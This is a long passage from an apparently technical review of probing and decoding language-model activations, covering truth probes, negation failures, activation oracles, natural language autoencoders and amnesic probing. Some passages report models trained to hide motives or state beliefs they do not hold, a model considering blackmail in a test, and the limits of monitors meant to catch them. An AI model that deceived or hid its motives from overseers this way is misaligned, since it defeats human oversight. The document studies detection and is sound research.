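α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

The output is Σ α_t (v · h_t). Training fits q, which picks out relevant activations; r, which favours early or late positions; and v, which reads the property. A probe can have several such "heads" and add up their outputs.

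If q and r are zero, every token gets the same weight and the probe reads the average activation. If r is very large, the probe reads only the last token. The best attention probe is therefore at least as good as the best of these simpler probes on the same data.

EleutherAI trained probes on activations from two small Gemma models. On one collection of text-classification datasets, probes that averaged activations across tokens beat probes that used only the last token, and attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging. On a second collection, last-token probes beat averaging, and attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. A last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe, so if an attention probe does worse, the cause must be limited data or imperfect training. The same reasoning applies to the choice of layer. LayerMix, which combines several layers,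 slightly outperformed the best single-layer probe.

Another option is to change the features instead of the position. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. An SAE probe is a linear classifier on the strengths of these entries:

z = max(0, Wh + b), p = σ(w · z + c)

The SAE has already learned W and b, so only w and c have to be learned from the labels. This could help when labels are scarce and one dictionary entry matches the property. The features are a function of h, so they add no information about the text beyond what h contains. A property the dictionary misses may become harder to read.

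Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes in 2025. According to EleutherAI, the SAE probes outperformed the ordinary ones less often when those included attention probes as well as last-token probes. Part of the SAE probes' apparent advantage therefore came from weak baselines.

### Facts in the weights that the activation lacks

A model can also store a fact in its weights without activating it at the token a probe reads. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work in six sentences. The researchers knew exactly what the training data contained, which is impossible with text from the internet.

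They first gave a model one biography per person, always with the facts in the same order. It memorised them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Average accuracy was 9.7%, mostly from birth dates, which always came directly after the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to explain the failure. They ran the biographies through the model and trained nearly linear probes on the final layer at six positions, each just before one of the facts. At the early positions, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, no better than guessing. At the word just before the employer's name, its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding details of the biography rather than from the person's name.

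A supervised probe near the name would therefore wrongly suggest that the model hasn't stored where the person works. The weights must store this fact in some form, because the model can predict the employer when it reaches that point in the biography. If the model can generate the whole biography from the name, its output will reveal the employer that the probe missed.

When the researchers instead gave each person five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, probes found all six facts with nearly 100% accuracy before any of them appeared in the text. Accuracy on questions about new people rose to 96.6%. Adding a second group of people with five varied biographies each also raised accuracy on the original group from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the original group's biographies stayed the same.

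So the same fact can be easy or impossible to read at a given token, depending on how the model learned it. Gekhman and colleagues avoid part of this problem by showing the model each candidate answer before probing it. Their probe measures whether the model recognises an answer, so it could still miss a fact that the model can retrieve only by reciting a longer text.

### Answers the model has not worked out yet

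Reciting a biography is a simple case of a more general limit, which is that a probe at the end of the question reads only what the model has computed so far. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it can continue a calculation by writing down intermediate steps. In the ant task from the section on control tasks, a linear probe did little better than guessing on long paths. A model that wrote down the ant's position after every move might still get the answer right.

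Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from a written chain of thought into a run that had to answer immediately. Their experiment covered 9,120 questions and between one and three million activations per layer for each model. Some of the copied activations led to a correct answer, but most did not, which shows that timing matters even within a chain. A probe for the answer could therefore fail at most positions in a chain that ends with the correct answer.

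However, more reasoning doesn't always make a model's written answers more accurate than a probe. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) used linear models on a language model's activations to estimate economic statistics. With only a few dozen labelled examples, the linear models were often more accurate than the language model's written estimates, especially for less common statistics. This also held for a reasoning model that does a lot of computation before it answers. This is likely because reasoning helps with answers that follow from other things the model knows, and obscure statistics often don't.

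### Decoders that answer in words

A probe returns a number for one property chosen in advance. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe a model trained to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. When asked, the oracle named the word.

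*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the usual training data, which has three parts:

- conversations with questions and answers about them, such as how the assistant was told to behave
- classification tasks with two possible answers
- ordinary web text, where the oracle has to predict the words before or after the activations it receives

The first two parts require answers that researchers already know, so an oracle is also a supervised decoder. It is far more flexible than a linear probe and starts with everything its underlying language model has learned.

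Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

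FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average gives 0.

The researchers first train both copies on text summaries written by another model, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. This training gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use them better. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

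A good reconstruction can still omit the property a user cares about. Suppose the direction that separates true statements from false ones accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations. An NLA could reach an FVE of 0.8 without mentioning truth, even if a linear probe could separate the statements perfectly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that an NLA might pick up information that a linear probe misses because it is stored nonlinearly.

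They do not compare NLAs with supervised probes on the same labelled property. Their tests mostly track how NLAs change during training. For instance, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. They also point out that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all these tests.

The clearest success is on a task that suits supervised probes badly, because training a probe for a hidden motive requires someone to suspect that motive first. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor tried to find the hidden motive of a model deliberately trained to behave badly. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools such as SAEs. This is evidence that NLAs can suggest what to look for, but not that they measure a known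 property better than a probe does.

An NLA also takes far more compute than a linear probe, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, while the probe computes one weighted sum. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for reading every token of a long transcript.

### Is the decoder reading or guessing?

A decoder built from a language model can give a correct answer that doesn't come from anything the model under study computed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the objection that the answer may come from the decoder's own knowledge or from the input text. Supervised probes have the same problem, since a probe may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model, but the decoder has already learned far more than any probe could from its labels.

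For example, a decoder might recover the words "Lyon is in France" from an activation and use its own knowledge of geography to call the statement true. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this the text-inversion confound and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. A useful control would give the same decoder only the text. If it did equally well, the test could not show that the activation had contributed anything beyond the text.

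NLAs are less exposed to this problem because they receive one activation at a time and have to describe it in under 500 tokens, so they can't copy a long text. But their explanations sometimes quote the input word for word. They also make false claims about it, such as naming a historical source that isn't in the text. Claims about general themes are correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable.

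Asking a direct question can make it easier for a model to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into activation oracles and found that rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. One oracle was asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks and invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question that could hint at what the user expects to hear.

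The auditing result is also confounded, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under audit, which had been trained on invented documents describing its own biases. The verbaliser could have recalled those documents from its weights instead of reading the motive from an activation. However, an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the underlying motive, while NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the motive. This is evidence against pure recall, because the choice of layer should matter much less if the texts came only from the verbaliser's weights.

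NLAs can also miss something that is obvious from the text. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Simply reading the transcripts revealed this suspicion more often than the NLA did. One reason is that the researchers applied the NLA to only 50 tokens per response, but even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, it produced explanations that didn't mention it. When an NLA doesn't mention a property, that is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack it, and the same is true when a probe fails to detect one.

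Anthropic nevertheless used NLAs in safety audits before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its researchers read the explanations for general themes and try to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

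## Does the ceiling hold on data the probe was not trained on?

A probe's score on one dataset is not a ceiling for any other. Training finds a direction that separates the training examples, and that direction may follow a cue that correlates with truth only in those examples. If the probe fails on new texts, the model may still represent truth there along a different direction, or it may no longer represent it in a form a probe can read. Researchers can investigate this by training a new probe on the new texts. If it does well, the activations still contain a usable signal that the old probe missed.

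### How a 95% probe falls to chance

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements about which country a city is in. By accident, 95% of the true statements name a famous city and 95% of the false ones name an obscure city. One coordinate of the activation is +1 for a famous city and −1 for an obscure one. Another coordinate encodes truth weakly, as +0.1 for a true statement and −0.1 for a false one.

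The class averages differ by 0.9 − (−0.9) = 1.8 in fame and by 0.2 in truth, so a mean-difference probe gives the score

1.8 × fame + 0.2 × truth = ±1.8 ± 0.02

Fame always decides the sign. The old probe and a fresh one, trained the same way on each new dataset, would have these accuracies:

| Test statements | Old probe | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 95% | 95% |
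| Fame unrelated to truth | 50% | 100% |
| 95% of true statements name an obscure city, 95% of false ones a famous city | 5% | 95% |

Held-out statements from the same source share the accident, so they can't reveal the problem. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights behaves the same way, because it would need a large weight to use the faint coordinate. The textual cues that inflated the scores of deception probes are real examples of such shortcuts.

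### Negation turns the probe around

Levinstein and Herrmann demonstrated this failure in 2023 in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe, an MLP, for LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers. The training data were true and false statements on topics such as animals, cities and companies. They trained the probe on all topics but one and tested it on the topic left out. They then tested probes on negated versions of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts was as follows, in per cent:

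| Test and training data | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, trained on other topics | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts, trained on other topics | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, trained on all topics plus negated company statements | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |

The probes in the last row were trained on the original version of every fact they were tested on, but still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data. But the last row is a weak test of whether negated examples help. The training data contained only 550 negated statements and about 16,000 others, so errors on the negated ones counted for little in training.

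CCS did no better, with 50% to 57% accuracy on pairs made of a statement and its negation. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect the negation. Subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this, but that stops only linear probes from separating the groups, and the reported probes were MLPs.

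In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failure on negated statements. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace, along one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. We can write the activation of a statement as

h = μ + τ(t_G + p t_P)

Here μ is the average for statements of that kind, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points the same way for affirmative and negated statements, but negation flips the sign of t_P's contribution.

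A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G − t_P), so their average scores on this probe differ by

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still scores true statements higher on average. If they are equally long, true and false statements get the same average score, and if t_P is longer, false statements score higher on average. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this cancellation to compute t_G, adding the true-minus-false difference for affirmative statements to the one for negated statements.

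For statements about cities, the direction t_P represents whether the city is in the country named, regardless of the word "not". This is because the product τp is +1 both for "Paris is in France" and for the false statement "Paris is not in France".

Which direction dominates depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers they worked on both. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore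 see the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth.

Depth doesn't explain everything, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements even at layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. The model's training also matters. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) took probes trained on simple geographic statements, at about two-thirds of each model's depth, and tested them on negated ones. Before the models had any training as assistants, the results, converted to AUROC, were 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus. After the models had supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, probes trained in the same way reached 0.69 and 0.98.

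### What a fresh probe can and cannot settle

In Laubrock's study, new probes trained on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly in all six base models. Laubrock takes this as evidence that the models had already combined each fact with the negation. But every statement in that set was negated, so a new probe could detect whether the city is in the country and learn from the labels to reverse the answer. It would then get a perfect score even if the model ignored the word "not".

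A better test uses one direction for both affirmative and negated statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G in Qwen3-32B and reports an AUROC of 1.0 within each group. A direction that tracked only whether the two places belong together would score false statements above true ones in one of the groups. So in this model, a linear probe can read whether a statement is true with negation taken into account, and a probe that fails on negated statements has learned the wrong direction.

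The same direction also worked well in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 held-out statements. This is less reassuring for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms, because with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it detected a median of only 50% of true statements.

Bürger and colleagues also tested their approach on lies that models told in 52 realistic scenarios. The summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy for their classifier, which separates truth from polarity, 79% for ordinary logistic regression, and 73% for CCS. The conference slides report 93.8% for their classifier. The logistic regression score was therefore not a ceiling here, even for another linear method.

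When asked whether t_G is a basic feature of the model or a combination of other features, Bürger replied that nobody can test every possible distribution shift. If it is a combination, those features could still diverge on some new kind of text.

### When statements stop looking familiar

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered the wording of true and false statements, and always trained and tested new probes on the altered versions. The changes included typos, extra punctuation, negation, translation into French or Spanish, and the inverted word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They used four datasets and ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

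To measure how unfamiliar a statement looks to a model, they used its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gives each of the N tokens a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. For OLMo, whose training data are public, higher perplexity was correlated with fewer matching word sequences in those data.

On simple true-or-false statements with their original wording, linear and nonlinear probes on Llama 3.1 8B both had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Both declined at similar rates as perplexity rose, and so did P(True), the probability the model itself assigns to a statement being true, which requires no trained probe. The decline was just as steep on multiple-choice questions the model normally answers correctly.

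Because the probes were newly trained, an outdated direction can't explain these results. More likely, truth became harder to read from the activations with all three methods. Typos can also garble the names a statement depends on, which removes information from the text itself. Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the results, because translation barely raised perplexity but lowered AUROC the most.

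The rates of decline are hard to compare across models and datasets. Haller and colleagues call their slopes "standardized", but one is −1.76, and a fully standardized slope with a single predictor can't fall below −1.

Negation did not lower the nonlinear probe's AUROC. Haller and colleagues infer that the problem was in Levinstein and Herrmann's trained probes, not the underlying representations. The result shows that the facts remained readable. But when a whole dataset is negated, a newly trained probe can reverse the sign, so the model may still represent affirmative and negated truth differently.

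### Harder questions and real conversations

Poulis and colleagues found a case where both the probe and the model's representation seem to limit performance. They trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and tested it on lists of five cities. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57, while a second probe, trained on the longer lists, reached 0.82. The difference of 0.25 is due to the first probe's direction. The second probe's remaining errors may occur because the model had not finished counting, or because a linear probe on the last token can't recover the count.

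Changing the topic hurt the probe much less than adding steps did. A probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. The same probe did far worse on sums with two or three steps. For simple facts, the directions learned with and without that request to judge were almost at right angles in many layers.

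The shifts in data are larger for lie detectors. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions generalized well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. In the longer conversations, the probe may be applied at the wrong position, since the last token comes well after the lie.

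In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold a belief and state the opposite. The models' written reasoning confirmed the hidden beliefs. Activation probes that worked when models were prompted to lie did much worse on these models. A detector based on output probabilities also did much worse, which suggests the problem is not specific to reading activations. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney notes that the verification favoured models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

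### Stress tests with a labelled ceiling

Canavan and colleagues studied how methods for eliciting the truth perform when the data are less convenient than usual. They trained a linear probe with correct labels on the target task and called it the "Supervised probe (ceiling)". They compared it with probes trained on an easier task and with unsupervised methods, including CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction in which the differences within contrast pairs vary most.

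**A more prominent feature than truth.** Each prompt showed Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. When the researchers added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution, and less than two when they changed its tense.

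CCS is vulnerable because a probe for agreement with the professor satisfies its loss as well as a probe for truth does. If "True" after a claim agrees with the professor, "False" after the same claim disagrees, so the agreement probe gives confident, opposite answers for the two versions.

The professor's opinion is chosen at random and is right only half the time, so training on the labels does not teach the supervised probe to use it. This protection for the ceiling depends on the random choice. If the professor were right 95% of the time in training, a supervised probe could learn to follow the professor's opinion, like the probe that followed the fame of a city.

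The problem also occurred without an added sentence. When prompts were about the factual correctness of politicians' statements, the answers still matched political leaning better than correctness. This held for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except ensembles of PCA probes. For online comments, the answers similarly matched toxicity better than sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

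Many real datasets are unbalanced, with few examples of what a monitor should catch. CCS and PCA did as well as on balanced data or better when trained only on incorrect mathematics solutions, but much worse when trained only on correct ones. Canavan and colleagues call the first result surprising. Unbalanced data should hurt CCS badly, because if every claim in the training data is false, every text ending in "True" is wrong and every text ending in "False" is right. Subtracting the average of each group should then also remove the truth signal.

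**Questions without a right answer.** The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and score the value judgements near the middle. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for mathematics and X is an equal mixture of both kinds of score. The value is 0.5 if the two kinds have the same distribution, and it approaches 1 if the political scores cluster around the mathematics average. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

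The supervised probe had an advantage on this test because its training labels gave every value judgement a target of 0.5, which marked those claims as having no right answer. Such a probe is a sensible yardstick when researchers already have the labels, but nobody could train one for questions that people can't check.

### From number comparisons to shell commands

One possible substitute is easy-to-hard generalisation, where researchers train on questions people can answer reliably and hope the result carries over to harder ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

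Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to separate safe from malicious sequences of ten shell commands (text instructions to a computer). The prompt described the task the commands were meant to perform and asked whether they looked suspicious. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when 99% or 100% of the command sequences in the training data were safe.

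The number probe is never trained on the commands, so it avoids the imbalance and can't have learned from its labels what a malicious command looks like. The model has to make that judgement when prompted, and the probe only has to detect whether an answer seems right. Its score is therefore better evidence of what the model itself worked out than an equal score from a probe trained on labelled commands.

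The result depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced training data. Either the smaller model judged the commands less well, or its judgements on numbers and commands lay along less similar directions. CCS's higher score shows that at least some of the performance the probe lost could be recovered from the smaller model's activations.

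The command data also contain a possible shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. A detector that used only this difference, and recognised it perfectly, would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79. The number probe could not have learned the shortcut from its labels, but the weaker model's commands could still have influenced Llama's judgement. Testing the probe only on sequences without such commands would show how much of the 0.87 remains.

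## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A high probe score shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but the model does not necessarily use it. The model uses the information only if changing it would change what the model goes on to compute. Researchers test this with causal interventions, in which they alter the activations and observe the output. They often find that the direction a probe reads best has little influence on behaviour, but these interventions can also give misleading results.

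### Information that nothing reads

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a language model with one added neuron that outputs −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every text. A probe can read gender from this neuron perfectly, although no later computation depends on it.

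Real models can contain similar by-products, because nothing in ordinary training forces a layer to delete details that later layers don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one network they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained a second network on the same number of unfiltered pairs and then probed both for tense. They did the same for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. Probe accuracy for one type of network was as follows, in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

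| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant in training made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text, but the probes still beat guessing when the networks started from random vectors. The filtering was imperfect, since the automatic rule for tense agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time.

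A synthetic task avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and a *c* was inserted into half the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks solved the task just as well but encoded the *c* less clearly, so spare capacity may be one reason networks retain information the task doesn't require.

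### Removing what a probe found

If a model uses a property, removing it from the activations should harm the model's performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT in this way:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as each word's part of speech.
2. Remove the directions the probe reads from every activation. For a single direction u of length 1, this means replacing h with h − (h · u)u.
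3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a linear probe does hardly better than always naming the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. They worked on the final layer, where BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal (the words were visible in the input). The other results were as follows, with accuracies in per cent:

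| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
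| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found the boundaries of phrases easily, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the number of directions removed varied widely between them. For grammatical relations, the procedure deleted nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, so even removing random directions did severe damage.

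The result for phrase boundaries also depends on whether the words BERT has to predict are hidden. When they were, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which would leave only traces of that information in the last layer.

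What a probe can decode is sometimes related to what the model uses. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which the ease of extracting a property, measured by description length, correlated with whether the model's predictions followed that property. Ease of extraction may therefore be a better clue than probe accuracy to whether the model uses a property, although the evidence is correlational.

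### When removal damages something else

A drop in performance after removing what a probe reads doesn't prove that the model used the property, because the probe can also pick up other features that correlate with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

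Suppose an activation has one coordinate for gender and one for profession, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the second coordinate alone. It makes no use of gender. Four kinds of example occur:

| Gender coordinate | Profession coordinate | After removal: gender | After removal: profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| −3 | +1 | −2 | +2 |

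A gender probe that reads only the first coordinate is always right, and its boundary is 1 away from the nearest example. A probe that adds the two coordinates is also always right, but its boundary is 1.41 away from every example. Training methods that maximise the distance to the nearest example, called the margin, therefore choose the sum. Logistic regression without a penalty also approaches the largest margin if trained long enough on separable data.

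Removing the probe's direction gives the last two columns. The classifier now receives a zero for the first two kinds of example, so its accuracy on them drops to chance. If those examples make up 90% of the data, its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 55%, and someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on gender.

Removing random directions would not expose this mistake in a large activation space, because random directions would mostly miss the profession coordinate. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues give the model the removed property as an extra input and retrain its output layer. If performance recovers, they take this as evidence that the removed property accounts for the damage. But the example passes this control too, because a retrained classifier could add the gender label (+1 or −1) to the remaining profession coordinate and get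 every case right.

Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers not to use a property, by holding it constant in the training data, and confirmed that removing the property still caused the problem. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the property was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing. Stopping early can even make a classifier start using the property. On a synthetic task, a classifier that had ignored sentence length became sensitive to it after partial removal, because the projection had mixed length with the feature the classifier used.

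### Removing, steering and swapping

Other interventions add to a direction or replace its value instead of deleting it. To see how they differ, suppose the rest of the model computes a single score r · h from the activation. For a direction u of length 1, the interventions change the score as follows:

- **Removal** changes it by −(h · u)(u · r).
- **Steering** adds αu to the activation, where α is a chosen dose, and changes the score by α(u · r).
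- **Swapping** gives one text the value that another text has along u, and changes the score by ((h_source − h_base) · u)(u · r).

If the later computation ignores u, then u · r is zero, and steering, removal and swapping all have no effect. But suppose the model responds to u while its activations hardly vary along u in normal text. Steering strongly along u would still change the output, so successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, not that the model ordinarily relies on it. Removal and swapping, by contrast, depend on the values along u that actually occur.

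Large doses can push activations to values that no text produces. Because real models aren't linear, this can trigger computations that the model never otherwise performs. Swapping reduces this risk by using values along u that occur on real text, although their combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

### Many directions with the same accuracy

Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which direction to test, because many directions can classify equally well. A 2023 replication of CCS used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Even linear probes with random, untrained weights scored well above 50%.

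As in the original study, the evaluation used whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the two sides gave the higher accuracy. This raises the score of a useless probe, but only to about 52% on average with 400 test questions, so it can't explain a high score. A more likely explanation is that truth accounts for a large share of the differences within contrast pairs. In D dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/D of both the squared distance between the class averages and the total noise. If the squared distance is large compared with the total noise, most random directions separate the classes fairly well.

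The replication then trained a series of CCS probes, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. CCS had therefore found one of at least 20 directions that classified truth almost equally well, and accuracy could not show which of them, if any, the model used.

However, 20 orthogonal directions need not be 20 separate representations of truth. Suppose truth is +1 or −1 on one coordinate and a second coordinate is always 0. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, and both classify perfectly because each includes the truth coordinate. Removing one of them can therefore leave behind information that the model uses. For example, removing (1, 1) turns the activation (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), and a model that uses the sign of the first coordinate behaves as before.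 INLP repeats the removal for this reason. Removing the difference between the class averages stops every linear probe from working at once, but this holds for almost any data (see the section on nonlinear probes) and doesn't identify the direction the model uses.

The highest-scoring probe can even be one of the worst guides. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, predicted people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. They compared ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated coordinates (their principal components), the weight on each is

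w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the coordinate's covariance with the birth year, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Least squares has λ = 0, so it divides by the variance alone. With 8,000 examples and birth years scaled to a standard deviation of 1, chance alone typically gives an irrelevant coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.001 a weight of about 11. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and a genuine correlation of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.5. With λ = 10,000, the weight of the irrelevant coordinate becomes negligible, while the genuine one keeps a weight of 0.22.

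The researchers then swapped values between people born in different decades and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved to match. They also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to make such swaps succeed and ignores decoding. The table gives mean squared errors:

| Direction | Decoding, same data | Decoding, held-out data | Predicted decade after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
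| Least squares | 0.067 | 0.38 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 0.28 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.69 | not reported | 6.4 |

The model's error is also 13.7 with no swap, so swapping along the least-squares direction had practically no effect. Testing on held-out data revealed the bad probe in this case, but not in a small transformer trained on an artificial random process. In that transformer, least squares had about a tenth of ridge regression's decoding error on held-out data, yet swaps along its direction still did almost nothing.

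Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by how well the swaps worked. Choosing it by decoding error could have given a different direction. Their theory covers probes for continuous quantities, but most truth probes use logistic regression. Still, the results are a clear counterexample to the idea that the best decoder best describes what the model represents.

### Can a causal account fit any network?

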